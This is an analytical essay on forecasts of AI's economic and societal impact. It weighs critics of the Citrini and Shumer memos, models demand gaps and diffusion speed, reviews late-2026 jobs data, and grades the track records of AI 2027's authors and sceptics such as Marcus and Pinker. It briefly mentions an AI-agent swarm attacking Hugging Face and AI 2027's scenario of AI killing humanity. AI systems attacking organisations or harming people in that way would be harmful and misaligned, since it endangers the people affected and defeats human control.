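Frank Flight wrote the best-known rebuttal for Citadel Securities (2026). He starts with signs that displacement had not begun. US unemployment was 4.28%, job postings for software engineers had risen 11% in a year, and the share of working-age adults who used generative AI for work every day was roughly stable. These were fair points against anyone who thought the crisis had started, but they are weaker evidence about 2028. A survey of workers can miss software agents that run without a human operator, and an 11% rise in postings doesn't show who gets the jobs.

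Flight also argues that computing costs would limit the damage. Replacing white-collar work would take orders of magnitude more computing power than people use now, so the price of computing would rise until some human workers were cheaper again. This limit is real but may be temporary. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that pace it would grow a hundredfold in three years, although the next chips will probably bring smaller gains. Citrini compares a $180,000 product manager with an agent costing $200 a month but gives no evidence that $200 would pay for a full month of such work.

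His historical argument is that productivity gains have raised living standards without making labour obsolete. In 1930, John Maynard Keynes correctly predicted enormous productivity growth but also expected a fifteen-hour working week. People mostly chose to consume more instead. This history is a good reason to expect new demand, though Citrini had already answered that earlier machines couldn't also do the new jobs.

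Flight's most technical objection is that a collapse in demand while measured output keeps rising "violates accounting identities", because GDP counted as spending has to equal GDP counted as output. In Citrini's own example, a company that replaces staff with AI cuts $30 million in wages and pays $15 million of that to AI suppliers. The other $15 million goes to the company's owners as profit or to its customers as lower prices. The people who own the machines can spend the income from them, even though, as Citrini jokes, the machines themselves spend nothing on discretionary goods.

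This rules out "ghost GDP" as a lasting condition, but it doesn't rule out the recession, because output and spending can fall together, and real GDP is falling in the memo by 2027. Citrini makes this confusing by writing about 2028 that "The output is still there".

Other economists argue that falling prices would act as the brake Citrini says is missing. Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, objects that Citrini never asks what happens when the services that displaced workers provided get much cheaper. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026), asks where AI companies' revenue would come from if nobody could afford what AI produces. Krugman similarly argues that when prices fall, households' money goes further, so they buy more of other things.

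Krugman's one exception is that AI could cause a recession if the people and firms it hurts have a lot of debt and must cut their spending sharply. He sees no evidence for this, but about a quarter of the memo concerns this scenario, and he doesn't discuss the memo's mortgage argument. Finviz quotes a reply that partly addresses the financial side: the economy was short of supply, not demand, and the Federal Reserve still had room to cut interest rates.

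### How much spending would someone have to replace?

The critics show that the income goes to somebody, but not that the new recipients will spend it as fast as the old ones did.

Take an economy with a total income of 100, of which 56 is wages and 44 is profits and other income from property. Suppose that workers spend 90 cents of each dollar and owners spend 20, the rates Imas uses. Consumption is then

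0.9 × 56 + 0.2 × 44 = 59.2

and the other 40.8 of spending comes from investment, government and net exports. Now move 10 from wages to profits, as in Citrini's story. Consumption becomes

0.9 × 46 + 0.2 × 54 = 52.2

To keep total spending at 100, investment and government spending have to rise by 7, to 47.8. With US GDP at about $33 trillion, that increase is $2.3 trillion a year.

The gap equals the income moved multiplied by the difference between the two spending rates. Rich owners spend a smaller share of their income, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the exact rate.

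| Income moved from wages to profits | Owners spend 20% | Owners spend 50% | Owners spend 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of GDP | 1.4% of GDP | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 5% of GDP | 3.5% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 10% of GDP | 7.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% |

If nothing fills the gap of 7, output falls by more than 7, because lower spending means lower incomes, which reduce spending again. In this example, output settles at 40.8 / (1 − 0.522), or about 85. That fall of about 15% would be several times deeper than the 2008–2009 recession.

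Building data centres couldn't fill that gap. Furman estimates that about 75% of data-centre investment is spent on imports, according to IBTimes UK, so only about a quarter of each dollar becomes demand for American output. To fill the gap, companies would have to spend an extra 28% of GDP on data centres. Other kinds of investment might do better, but Imas points out that interest rates may not be able to fall far enough to make firms invest. Fornaro and Wolf model how automation can leave an economy with weak demand and interest rates that can't fall further, and suggest employment subsidies as a remedy.

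Government could fill the gap more easily. It could do so by borrowing about 7.8% of GDP and paying it to workers who spend 90% of it. Citrini recalls that Washington accepted deficits of 15% of GDP during the pandemic. The obstacle is politics, and some of the memo's critics offer less reassurance about that than they first seem to. Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* says that if AI does crash the economy, "we know how to deal with it". But Krugman predicted in November that if the AI boom collapsed within two years, the White House and Congress would fail to agree on any fiscal response.

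My example also leaves out falling prices, which Imas includes. In his version, labour's share falls from 60% to 5%, prices fall by 30%, and GDP still drops by 48%. He argues that GDP is unlikely to shrink in practice because labour's share would have to collapse. With his numbers, though, GDP starts to shrink as soon as labour's share falls below about 57%. He assumes that the lower prices raise households' basic consumption by only about 5%. If they raised it by 18%, labour's share could fall from 60% to 50% without GDP shrinking.

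His optimism therefore rests mainly on assumptions this simple version leaves out: savings turn into investment, people find new things to want, and governments act before GDP shrinks. These are good reasons to expect disappointing growth rather than a collapse, but they are judgments about people and institutions that the model doesn't prove.

Chen tries to calculate how fast AI must improve before the loop runs out of control. The threshold is supposed to rise when the economy creates new jobs faster, which makes sense. But the printed proof has a sign problem, because its formula implies that faster displacement makes the economy *more* stable, while Chen asserts the reverse in the next sentence. The model is useful for seeing which quantities matter, but its threshold isn't reliable.

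Even a complete refutation of the crash wouldn't settle how income will be distributed, and workers could still lose their careers while GDP holds steady. Lichtenberg counters Citadel's argument with the "Engels' pause", a period early in Britain's industrial revolution when output grew while wages stagnated. Cowen acknowledges that his argument doesn't promise a fair distribution, and he worries that people won't move quickly enough to the regions that get richer.

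### Whether diffusion takes decades

The speed of adoption determines whether an economy has time to adjust. Anil Kashyap, one of the economists behind the Kent Clark Center's survey, objects that Citrini "assumes large organizations respond way, way more quickly than is plausible".

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, developed this point into a general theory in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products, which they call diffusion. Diffusion depends on how fast people, organisations and laws change, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades, even if the models improve quickly. Their main precedent is electricity. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until owners redesigned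 the building and the work around it, and the gains took about 40 years to show up in productivity statistics.

They also warn against judging AI use by the number of users. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but most used it rarely, so it was involved in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Federal Reserve economists Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, find that adoption is growing rapidly among consumers and firms, but that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

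The difference between slow and fast diffusion is easy to put into numbers. Chen describes adoption with an S-shaped curve:

share of tasks automated = c / (1 + e^(−κ(t − t₀)))

Here c is the final share, κ is the speed of adoption, and t₀ is the date when adoption reaches half its final share. Going from 10% to 90% of the final share takes about 4.4/κ years. Under Chen's middle assumptions, c is about 48% of all tasks in the economy. If that spread takes 40 years, firms automate about 1.3% of all tasks in the busiest year. If it takes five, they automate about 10%. The final share is the same either way, but an economy that creates new work at a steady pace could cope much better with the slower path.

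There are good reasons to think AI will spread faster than electricity did. Firms can start using it over the internet on computers they already own, without rebuilding anything. New firms can also organise themselves around AI from the start and take business from slower ones. Some of this seems to be happening, since Carollo and colleagues find that companies producing AI models already account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output.

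Aschenbrenner has a stronger reply. Today's AI takes a lot of work to fit into a company, but he expects AI that can do a whole remote job to fit in much as a new employee does. Companies might therefore skip years of slow integration and adopt it all at once. If so, slow diffusion up to now is weak evidence of how quickly AI will spread after it reaches that level.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since accepted part of this. In late 2025 they wrote a piece with Kokotajlo, Lifland and another *AI 2027* author, in which both sides agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether such AI is coming soon, and the capability evidence bears on that question.

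The diffusion argument is also much stronger against some memos than others. The Citrini and Shumer forecasts depend on thousands of ordinary firms changing how they work, while the research loop in *AI 2027* depends on only one AI company using its own product. A hospital that takes fifteen years to adopt AI would slow the loss of hospital jobs but not the research loop.

### Shumer's job claims

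Shumer's experience of programming shows only that AI can do certain tasks, which is not enough to support his conclusion that everyone who works at a screen is next. A job includes many tasks, plus responsibility for the result. OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks its researchers gave them in October. Programming also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can test whether code works.

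Automating some of a job's tasks can increase the demand for people who do it. In experiments that Chen cites, AI made workers 14% to 56% faster at particular tasks, and in customer support the newest workers gained most. The experiments don't show whether employers would respond by hiring more beginners, since they become useful sooner, or by producing the same amount with fewer people.

The essay's most precise claim, which Shumer borrows from Amodei, is that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years. Counting from the essay's publication, that means between February 2027 and February 2031. The early date is two months away, and nothing in the employment data suggests that half of those jobs will be gone by then. The forecast could still come true by the later date, so anyone who repeats it should say which date they mean.

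Shumer argues that displaced workers will have no neighbouring field to move into, because AI is improving at everything at once. Ramírez and colleagues disagree. They think the US could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, with much of the growth in healthcare, construction and management. But they estimate that about 11 million workers (range 6 to 16 million) may need to change occupation. Only one in seven could move with little or no retraining, and roughly 85% of the growing jobs require some credential.

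So even a fairly optimistic forecast predicts a long and difficult adjustment. The adjustment would fail altogether if AI learned the new jobs as fast as people retrained for them, which both Shumer and Citrini expect. Shumer gives almost no evidence for this outside programming. Construction and nursing also require physical work, which an agent that only operates a computer can't do.

### Jobs and growth in late 2026

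By November 2026 there was some data that might show AI's effect on employment. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report from the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US. The report puts US white-collar employment at about 31.9 million, 1.5 million lower than if its 2005–2019 trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

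The researchers conclude that employers never hired these people, rather than laying them off. This weakens a popular reply to the memos that AI can't be displacing anyone because layoffs are low. Chen had predicted in March that a hiring freeze would probably show up before mass layoffs, and would be harder to notice because it doesn't produce unemployment claims. In Citrini's story, too, openings for office jobs shrink in late 2026 while openings in construction and healthcare hold up.

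But the 1.5 million figure depends on a trend line drawn through the years before the pandemic, and it doesn't identify a cause. The researchers themselves mention higher interest rates and the unwinding of the pandemic hiring boom. The timing also makes AI an unlikely cause of the early losses. In April 2023, GPT-4 was a month old, and METR puts its time horizon at about four minutes.

A smaller finding in the same report fits an AI explanation better. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while the share across the whole economy hardly changed. Even so, that average includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, when technology companies, which also use AI heavily, hired unusually many people.

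If AI caused all 1.5 million missing jobs and everyone who would have held one were unemployed, this would add 0.9 percentage points to the unemployment rate, given a US labour force of about 170 million. The rise from about 4.3% to 10.2% in Citrini's scenario requires roughly 10 million more unemployed people. The Burning Glass figures are therefore compatible with the first step of that scenario, and also with a much milder one in which job losses go no further.

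AI's effect on GDP is easier to find, but so far it comes mostly from building AI rather than using it. Furman ran the Federal Reserve's main economic model with and without the data-centre boom. Published estimates look inconsistent because they measure different things.

| Source | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Furman | Level of GDP, from data centres alone | 0.3% higher |
| Furman | Level of GDP, with the rise in AI shares included | 0.6% higher |
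| Capital Economics | Growth during 2025, from AI investment | 0.3 percentage points |
| Federal Reserve economists | Annualised growth in the first quarter of 2026, from AI investment | 0.73 of 2.1 percentage points |

The last estimate comes from Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Growth at an annual rate of 0.73 points for one quarter raises the level of GDP by less than 0.2%, although the figure sounds much larger than Furman's. CBS News, which reports the Capital Economics figure, also says that AI-related spending was about 20% of US GDP over a year. That would be more than $6 trillion, over six times global investment in AI at the time, so the writer presumably meant a share of GDP *growth*.

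Furman's simulation deliberately leaves out any productivity gain from people using AI. He thinks a small one has begun but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues also find small effects, and they think the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes that predate generative AI. In Citrini's scenario, output per hour was already rising in 2026 at rates not seen since the 1950s. That hasn't happened, and without it AI would not produce enough cheap output to displace workers on the scale the memo describes.

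None of this shows that the effects will stay small. The effects of electricity didn't, and the most capable agents are only months old. Good employment figures may also be a poor guide to what happens in a recession. In Furman's model, the AI boom lowers unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points, mostly by raising share prices, and a market fall would reverse that. His greater fear, which he told Krugman and Bernstein in November "terrifies" him, is that companies would use a recession to lay off people whose work AI can do and then not hire them back in the recovery.

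## Weigh interests and track records on both sides

Few readers can check a simulation or an argument about national accounts, so many judge the author instead. They ask what the author gains if people believe the memo, and whether the author has been right before. Both questions are useful, but readers tend to ask them only about the side they already distrust.

### What an interest can show

Shumer has an obvious interest, since he runs a company that makes an AI writing tool, and his essay tells readers to pay for the best AI models. In September 2024 he announced Reflection 70B, a modified version of a Meta model, as the best open model in the world. Independent testers couldn't reproduce its scores, and some users suspected that the online demo was running a rival company's model. Shumer apologised for getting ahead of himself, and his collaborator later blamed part of the discrepancy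 on a bug in the testing code.

This history matters more for Shumer than for most authors because much of his evidence is his own account of his work. A rough calculation shows how much a financial interest should weaken such testimony. Suppose an observer with nothing to gain would write an alarmed essay 60% of the time if AI were about to transform office work, and 10% of the time if it weren't. The essay is then six times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so a reader who gave the claim a 30% chance should raise that to 72%. Now suppose the writer sells AI tools, and would write the essay 90% of the time if the claim were true and 60% of the time if it were false. The essay is now only 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true, so the same reader should go up to only 39%.

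If the author would have written the same essay whatever the facts, the reader should stay at 30%. The author's interest is not a reason to go lower. It also doesn't affect evidence from other sources, since METR's measurements are the same whoever cites them. An interest is therefore a reason to check the evidence, and a reader who has checked it can mostly ignore the interest.

Aschenbrenner runs a fund that invests on his thesis, so he gains if other investors come to share his view, even if AGI never arrives. But he seems to have started the fund because he already believed the thesis, so the fund is a poor explanation for his belief. It would better explain a later failure to change his mind, because he could lose clients if he publicly retreated. Readers can watch whether he revises his forecasts when the evidence turns against them.

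Kokotajlo, by contrast, acted against his financial interest. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* recalls that he resigned from OpenAI in 2024, saying that the company wasn't behaving responsibly. At the time, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it or lose their vested shares. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he put the shares at about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI dropped the condition after a public outcry, and he kept them. His refusal is strong evidence that he means what he says, but not that his estimates of doubling times are right. He also now leads a group whose reputation depends on its forecasts.

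Critics have interests too. Citadel Securities makes its money from trading, and its customers trade the shares that Citrini's memo drove down. Marcus writes a newsletter for people who want to read doubts about AI. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, Andrew Ng (2025) accuses companies that train large models of pushing governments to burden their competitors, including those that release open models. He also says a few entrepreneurs have used the supposed dangers of their products to attract investors. Ng invests in AI and teaches it, and stricter rules on open models would hurt many of the startups he works with.

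AI companies may have commercial reasons both to exaggerate AI's dangers and to play them down, so finding a commercial motive doesn't help a reader choose between alarm and reassurance. The suspicion that warnings are marketing has become common. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the industry's boosters and doomers both proclaim the technology's power and, fairly, that journalists believe both too easily. But companies also have reasons to play down the danger, because frightened voters might demand regulation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, supported Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI rules, and only this autumn backed out of a second $25 million donation, according to the show notes of Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*.

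Marketing is an especially poor explanation for warnings from people who leave AI companies. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, quit Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* says many critics on the left replied that the companies were just trying to scare people, and warns that this reply fits the critics' existing assumptions too easily. The article is also scathing about insiders' probabilities of extinction and asks where the numbers come from, which is a more useful question than whether the companies are trying to scare people. Opponents of AI safety have also turned to personal attacks. In October, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #189* described attacks on anyone associated with AI safety as the main strategy for stopping its growing support.

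### The argument from past false alarms

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, from April 2026, makes the best case for discounting warnings as a group. It observes that for as long as anyone alive can remember, people have expected industrial technology to destroy civilisation, whether through nuclear war, pollution and exhausted resources, overpopulation, or global warming. The first widespread public fear of this kind came after the First World War, when writers everywhere worried that increasingly powerful weapons would destroy civilisation. Civilisation has survived, and the essay concludes that the demand for apocalyptic stories greatly exceeds the supply of real ones.

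The essay also grants that each prediction has its own reasoning, which needs its own evaluation. That concession matters because a count of failures gives very different answers depending on what goes into it. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for estimating a chance from few cases, gives

chance next time = (times it happened + 1) / (cases + 2)

Palladium gives five examples from before AI, if the interwar fear counts as one, and none came true. The formula then gives 1/7, or 14%. It gives about 0.5% for someone who collects 200 pamphlets and sermons, while someone who thinks AI resembles none of these has no cases to enter.

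A reader could also use past forecasts about AI itself as the comparison class. The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

| Comparison class | Came true | Chance the formula gives |
|---|---|---|
| Palladium's technological apocalypses | 0 of 5 | 14% |
| Every such warning, supposing there were 200 | 0 of 200 | 0.5% |
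| Machines better than people at nearly all cognitive work | No cases | 50%, which is just the formula's starting assumption |
| The State of AI Report's own forecasts | 33 of 69 | 48% |

No single row is right for every forecast. The first two concern the end of civilisation, so they bear on the darker ending of *AI 2027* but hardly at all on its date for a superhuman coder. A critic who answers a forecast about coding with a list of failed apocalypses is therefore using the wrong comparison. Citrini predicts a recession, and recessions happen regularly.

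Extinction predictions pose a further problem, because no one would be left to record one that came true. Every surviving civilisation therefore sees only false alarms, whether it has been safe all along or very lucky. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence from survival, but the zero in the table is clearly weaker evidence than a zero for predictions of bridge failures would be.

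Smaller disasters and near misses don't have this problem, since people survive to record them. Palladium credits some interwar writers with foreseeing the mass bombing of cities, though they greatly overestimated what it would achieve. Their forecasts are evidence about this kind of fear, because the weapons arrived and civilisation survived. The survivorship argument also doesn't excuse an author who gets the date of AGI or 10% unemployment wrong, because people will still be around to see the error.

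### Marcus's charge that the warnings backfired

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (March 2026), Marcus argued that people who warn that AGI is near had made projections that were far off, and that by overselling the technology they had sped up the race they wanted to slow.

For the first, he quotes the writer Casey Mock, who calls the doomers' forecasts wrong "nearly without exception". Mock objects that they treat politicians as game pieces who respond sensibly to good arguments. That is a good criticism of many scenarios, but checking "nearly without exception" would require a list of the forecasts and an account of how Mock graded them, and the passage contains neither.

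According to the second charge, claims that language models would soon change the world gave AI companies free publicity, which helped make them rich. The claims also persuaded the White House that the models were vital to the nation. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei resisted the use of his AI for mass surveillance and for drones with no human in the loop, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned to OpenAI, which signed a contract that Marcus considers full of loopholes. Marcus thinks the hype is part of the reason Hegseth pushed so hard.

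This argument has some merit. Several leading AI companies were started by people who worried about AI. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程* summarises a public letter in which Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who thinks the doomers exaggerate, makes the same point. But nobody can observe what would have happened without the warnings. Investors had other reasons to fund products whose sales were growing several times over each year, and governments would probably have noticed tools that write code and find security flaws anyway.

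Later events also complicate the verdict. Coxon's resignation put the danger on national news in September. Amodei then called for a coordinated slowdown, and by Noahpinion's account Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis quickly agreed. Amodei cited an attack by a swarm of AI agents on the company Hugging Face and the prospect of AI that improves itself, so years of warnings may be only partly responsible. Still, if the warnings had only sped up the race, we would not expect the leaders of competing AI companies to support a slowdown. How much they will slow down is unknown.

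The two charges are also separate, because whether a warning is true doesn't determine whether it does harm or good. If the warnings did bring in more money and government support, they also made early dates more likely to come true.

### How to score a forecast

To score a track record, an evaluator first picks checkable claims and decides what would count as success before looking at the outcomes. The evaluator then counts misses as well as hits and compares the result with what rivals said at the time.

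People most often skip the last step, which is to compare a forecaster's predictions with rivals' answers to the same questions. A 48% hit rate, like the State of AI Report's, would be excellent if the predictions were surprising but terrible if they were obvious, and it's hard to tell which they were without that comparison.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey that avoids the problem. Around the end of 2024, 421 people began answering the same questions about AI in 2025. Most were fairly new to the field, and half of the respondents expected AI to be able to do every job by 2030.

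| Question | Value at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

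They forecast most benchmarks well, underestimated revenue by half, and expected three times as much public concern as there was. Some of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure.

Where a forecast is a probability, the usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings in several areas. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for biological and similar weapons, and 65% for AI acting autonomously. All three ratings rose, so the score is

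(0.4² + 0.7² + 0.35²) / 3 ≈ 0.26

That is slightly worse than answering 50% each time, even though two of the three answers were on the right side. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone by, and most of the track records people quote in arguments about AI are also too short.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* contains enough numerical predictions to grade, and in February 2026 its authors graded those for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) converts each prediction's result into a pace, where 1x means exactly on schedule. For example, the scenario had AI companies reach a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation around October, six months after publication, or roughly a third of the predicted pace.

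The overall figure was about 65%. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was surprisingly slow. The story had predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. AI's speedup of software research was also behind schedule. The project had lowered its estimate of the speedup for early 2025, so its new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the story. Revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon matched the central path of the project's model, at 1.04x, but reached only 0.66x of the path on the faulty graph that most readers had seen.

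The project judged most of the story's descriptions on schedule, including coding tools that worked more independently and agents that were useful but unreliable. One clear miss was the leading company's advantage over its rivals, which was three to nine months in the story but which the project estimated at zero to two months in reality. The project also admitted that some of the correct passages described things already true when it published them.

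The 65% depends on the weighting. Counting every prediction equally gives an average of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The AI Futures Project averaged over categories instead, which made its own record look worse. It deserves credit for that, although it would have done better to choose the method before publishing the scenario.

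Rival forecasters at the time made some of the same mistakes. Those in the survey also overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. Their revenue forecasts were much worse, but they had made them months earlier, with less information.

In August 2026 the project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90% of the predicted pace. It had also dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including those for mid-2025 benchmarks, where it had done badly, and late-2025 computing power, where it had done well. The two estimates therefore aren't fully comparable, and some of the apparent improvement may come from dropping those predictions.

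The August review reports several misses. In the story, China's government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026 and makes getting chips a priority. The project saw no sign of this. The story's leading company also has enough security to keep out major criminal hackers and disloyal staff, which the project doesn't think Anthropic or OpenAI has achieved. The project called its forecast of public attention its biggest error, because the survey it had chosen as a measure showed no rise. It wondered whether a different measure would have been better. Perhaps, but it should have decided that in April 2025, and it was right to count the miss anyway.

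Some of these may only be delayed. At 75% of the predicted pace, events the story places in mid-2026 should happen around the end of 2026, so the China prediction is only now due. Public attention has clearly grown since Coxon's resignation.

### What 75% of the pace implies

The project turned its estimate into a date by stretching the story's calendar:

real months since April 2025 = months in the story / pace

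In the story, AI takes over coding around January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 75% of that pace, it would take 21 / 0.75 = 28 months, until August 2027. The project rounds this to "mid-2027" for its Automated Coder. The story's superhuman coder, a slightly harder milestone, arrives in March 2027, so using it instead would give later dates.

| Pace | Coding automated in January 2027 in the story | Superhuman coder in March 2027 in the story |
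|---|---|---|
| 60% | March 2028 | June 2028 |
| 70% | October 2027 | end of 2027 |
| 75% | August 2027 | October 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | May 2027 |

The division assumes that the pace stays the same. In February, when the estimate was 65%, the project also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the start of the takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2028. The August calculation leaves this out. Using a single pace also hides how much the pace differs between measures. Some forecasts for the end of 2026 are now close enough to grade.

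| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Evidence by early December | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes software research 1.9x as fast | METR's figures imply about 1.7x for all progress at Anthropic, with a wide margin of error | Roughly on time |
| The leading company earns $55 billion a year | Anthropic was approaching $45 billion in May | Probably met |
| An 80% time horizon of three working weeks | About nine hours for OpenAI's models, by Naam's benchmark-based estimate | About a year late |

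The last result comes from counting doublings. Going from nine hours to three working weeks (120 hours) takes 3.7 doublings, or 13 months at one doubling every 3.6 months. If Naam's estimate is wrong by a factor of two, the delay is between 10 and 17 months. So a reader who trusts time horizons will expect the milestones in *AI 2027* well after mid-2027, even though the scenario looks on schedule when judged by revenue.

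All of the official grades come from people with a stake in the result. The project decided which vague sentences to call "broadly accurate", and Kokotajlo uses the pace estimate to support his current forecast. Publishing the spreadsheet helps, because others can reweight it. An outside grader is better still, as in *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades Aschenbrenner's series. It marks as wrong his prediction that secret algorithms would give America a lasting lead, because Chinese models are only three to six months behind. It leaves his dates for AGI and a government project open, and does not count his revenue forecast as a success despite favourable headlines.

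### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo's older forecast is harder to dismiss as a short-range guess. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 Looks Like," an essay describing AI year by year. He anticipated training runs costing $100 million, models that reason in writing before answering, and American controls on chip exports. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that someone who didn't notice the essay's date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. OpenAI hired him a year after the essay appeared.

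Scott Alexander wrote that verdict and also helped write *AI 2027*, so readers should look at the essay's misses as well. It predicted that AI would match experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta built a strong player in 2022. It also predicted that AI propaganda would divide the internet into separate political territories far more than it has.

This record also reflects a selection effect, since many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021 and readers remember this essay because it did well. Even so, getting so much right over four years is unusual and deserves more weight than a good year on benchmarks. It is a reason to trust Kokotajlo's sense of where the technology is going. But the essay stopped at 2026, before the feedback loop that his later dates depend on, so it doesn't test his judgment about that loop.

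### The sceptics' record

*Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* (2022) records what both sides thought before ChatGPT. Pinker, Marcus and others were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. In one of Marcus's examples, the models of the time gave the wrong answer to a question about putting two trophies on a table and adding a third.

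In a 2026 open letter to Pinker, Alexander uses this history against him. He argues that in 2019, around the time of GPT-2, Pinker doubted further progress, that in 2022 he guessed larger models wouldn't fix the blunders, and that in 2023 he wrote that he doubted AI would "improve exponentially". GPT-4 could add the trophies, and by autumn 2026 OpenAI's models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

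The 2023 doubt was badly wrong on the best available measure, METR's 50% horizon. That horizon has grown from about four minutes for GPT-4 to about a working week, a 600-fold increase in under four years. But Alexander chose which of his opponents' statements to quote, and his selection is no fairer a sample than one they would have chosen themselves. His own central prediction, that AI will at some point exceed human intelligence, can't be proven wrong because it has no date.

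In September, Pinker admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and hadn't foreseen how recklessly companies would release them. Much of the rest of his case can't be scored. A passage in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) calls discussions of the threat "unmoored" from biology, psychology and real AI, an argument that could be right or wrong however well AI does on benchmarks.

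Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate with money at stake. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, saying that bets should be about verifiable predictions, not about which speaker wins over an audience. He is right, and a list of such predictions from each of them would have been more useful than the debate. Pinker also stands by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", but that word doesn't specify a probability.

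Pinker's longer reply in November, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), treats *AI 2027* more fairly than many critics do. He says that 2027 was the authors' most likely year and that their medians were later. But he gives the year while discussing when AI might exterminate humanity, and adds that it is six weeks away. The 2027 date was for AGI. The killing in the scenario happens in mid-2030, as the passage at the top of his essay shows.

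Being right about capability doesn't settle the argument about catastrophe either. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson was on the side that was right about capability in 2022, yet he put the chance that superintelligent AI destroys humanity at only 2%. He says, half joking, that this is the geometric mean of the 50% his rationalist friends would consider sane and the 0.1% his other friends would.

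Marcus is easier to grade because he gives dates. Musk had said AGI might arrive in 2025, and Marcus correctly predicted that it wouldn't. In summer 2025 he listed about a dozen weaknesses of language models, such as false statements, illegal chess moves and poor planning, and wrote that expecting all of them to be solved in 24 to 36 months (by mid-2027 to mid-2028) "beggars belief".

The word "all" makes this a safe prediction, since one remaining weakness is enough to make Marcus right. Grading each item separately is more informative, and some now look wrong. For example, Marcus saw no evidence that AI could outcompete human scientists except in menial work like autocomplete for coding, but Zvi Mowshowitz reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. Other items, such as the absence of "principled solutions", have no agreed test,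 so Marcus can probably keep them on the list for as long as he wants.

Experts without a public position have also underestimated the pace of AI progress. *Through a glass darkly* (Alexander, 2023) notes in its abstract that researchers surveyed in 2022 often misjudged milestones that AI had already reached. But believing AGI is near doesn't seem to make people better at forecasting a single year of progress. In the 2025 survey, those who expected AI to do every job by 2030 scored slightly worse than those who expected it later, though the difference could easily be chance.

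Marcus has also accepted a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that comes close to what Pinker asked for. They agreed on ten tasks, from following the plot of a new film to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

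## Turn the assessment into a probability and a decision

Neither the memo writers nor their critics have a good enough record for readers to adopt their dates. Their forecasts can still help readers form their own estimates, once readers know how the forecasts were made and how much they overlap.

### How the AI 2027 authors changed their minds

For years, Kokotajlo and Lifland mostly moved their AGI forecasts earlier. The AI Futures Project's history of its members' forecasts reconstructs Kokotajlo's median as about 2070 in 2018 and 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021 and 2031 when *AI 2027* came out. Since then the dates have moved later, then earlier again.

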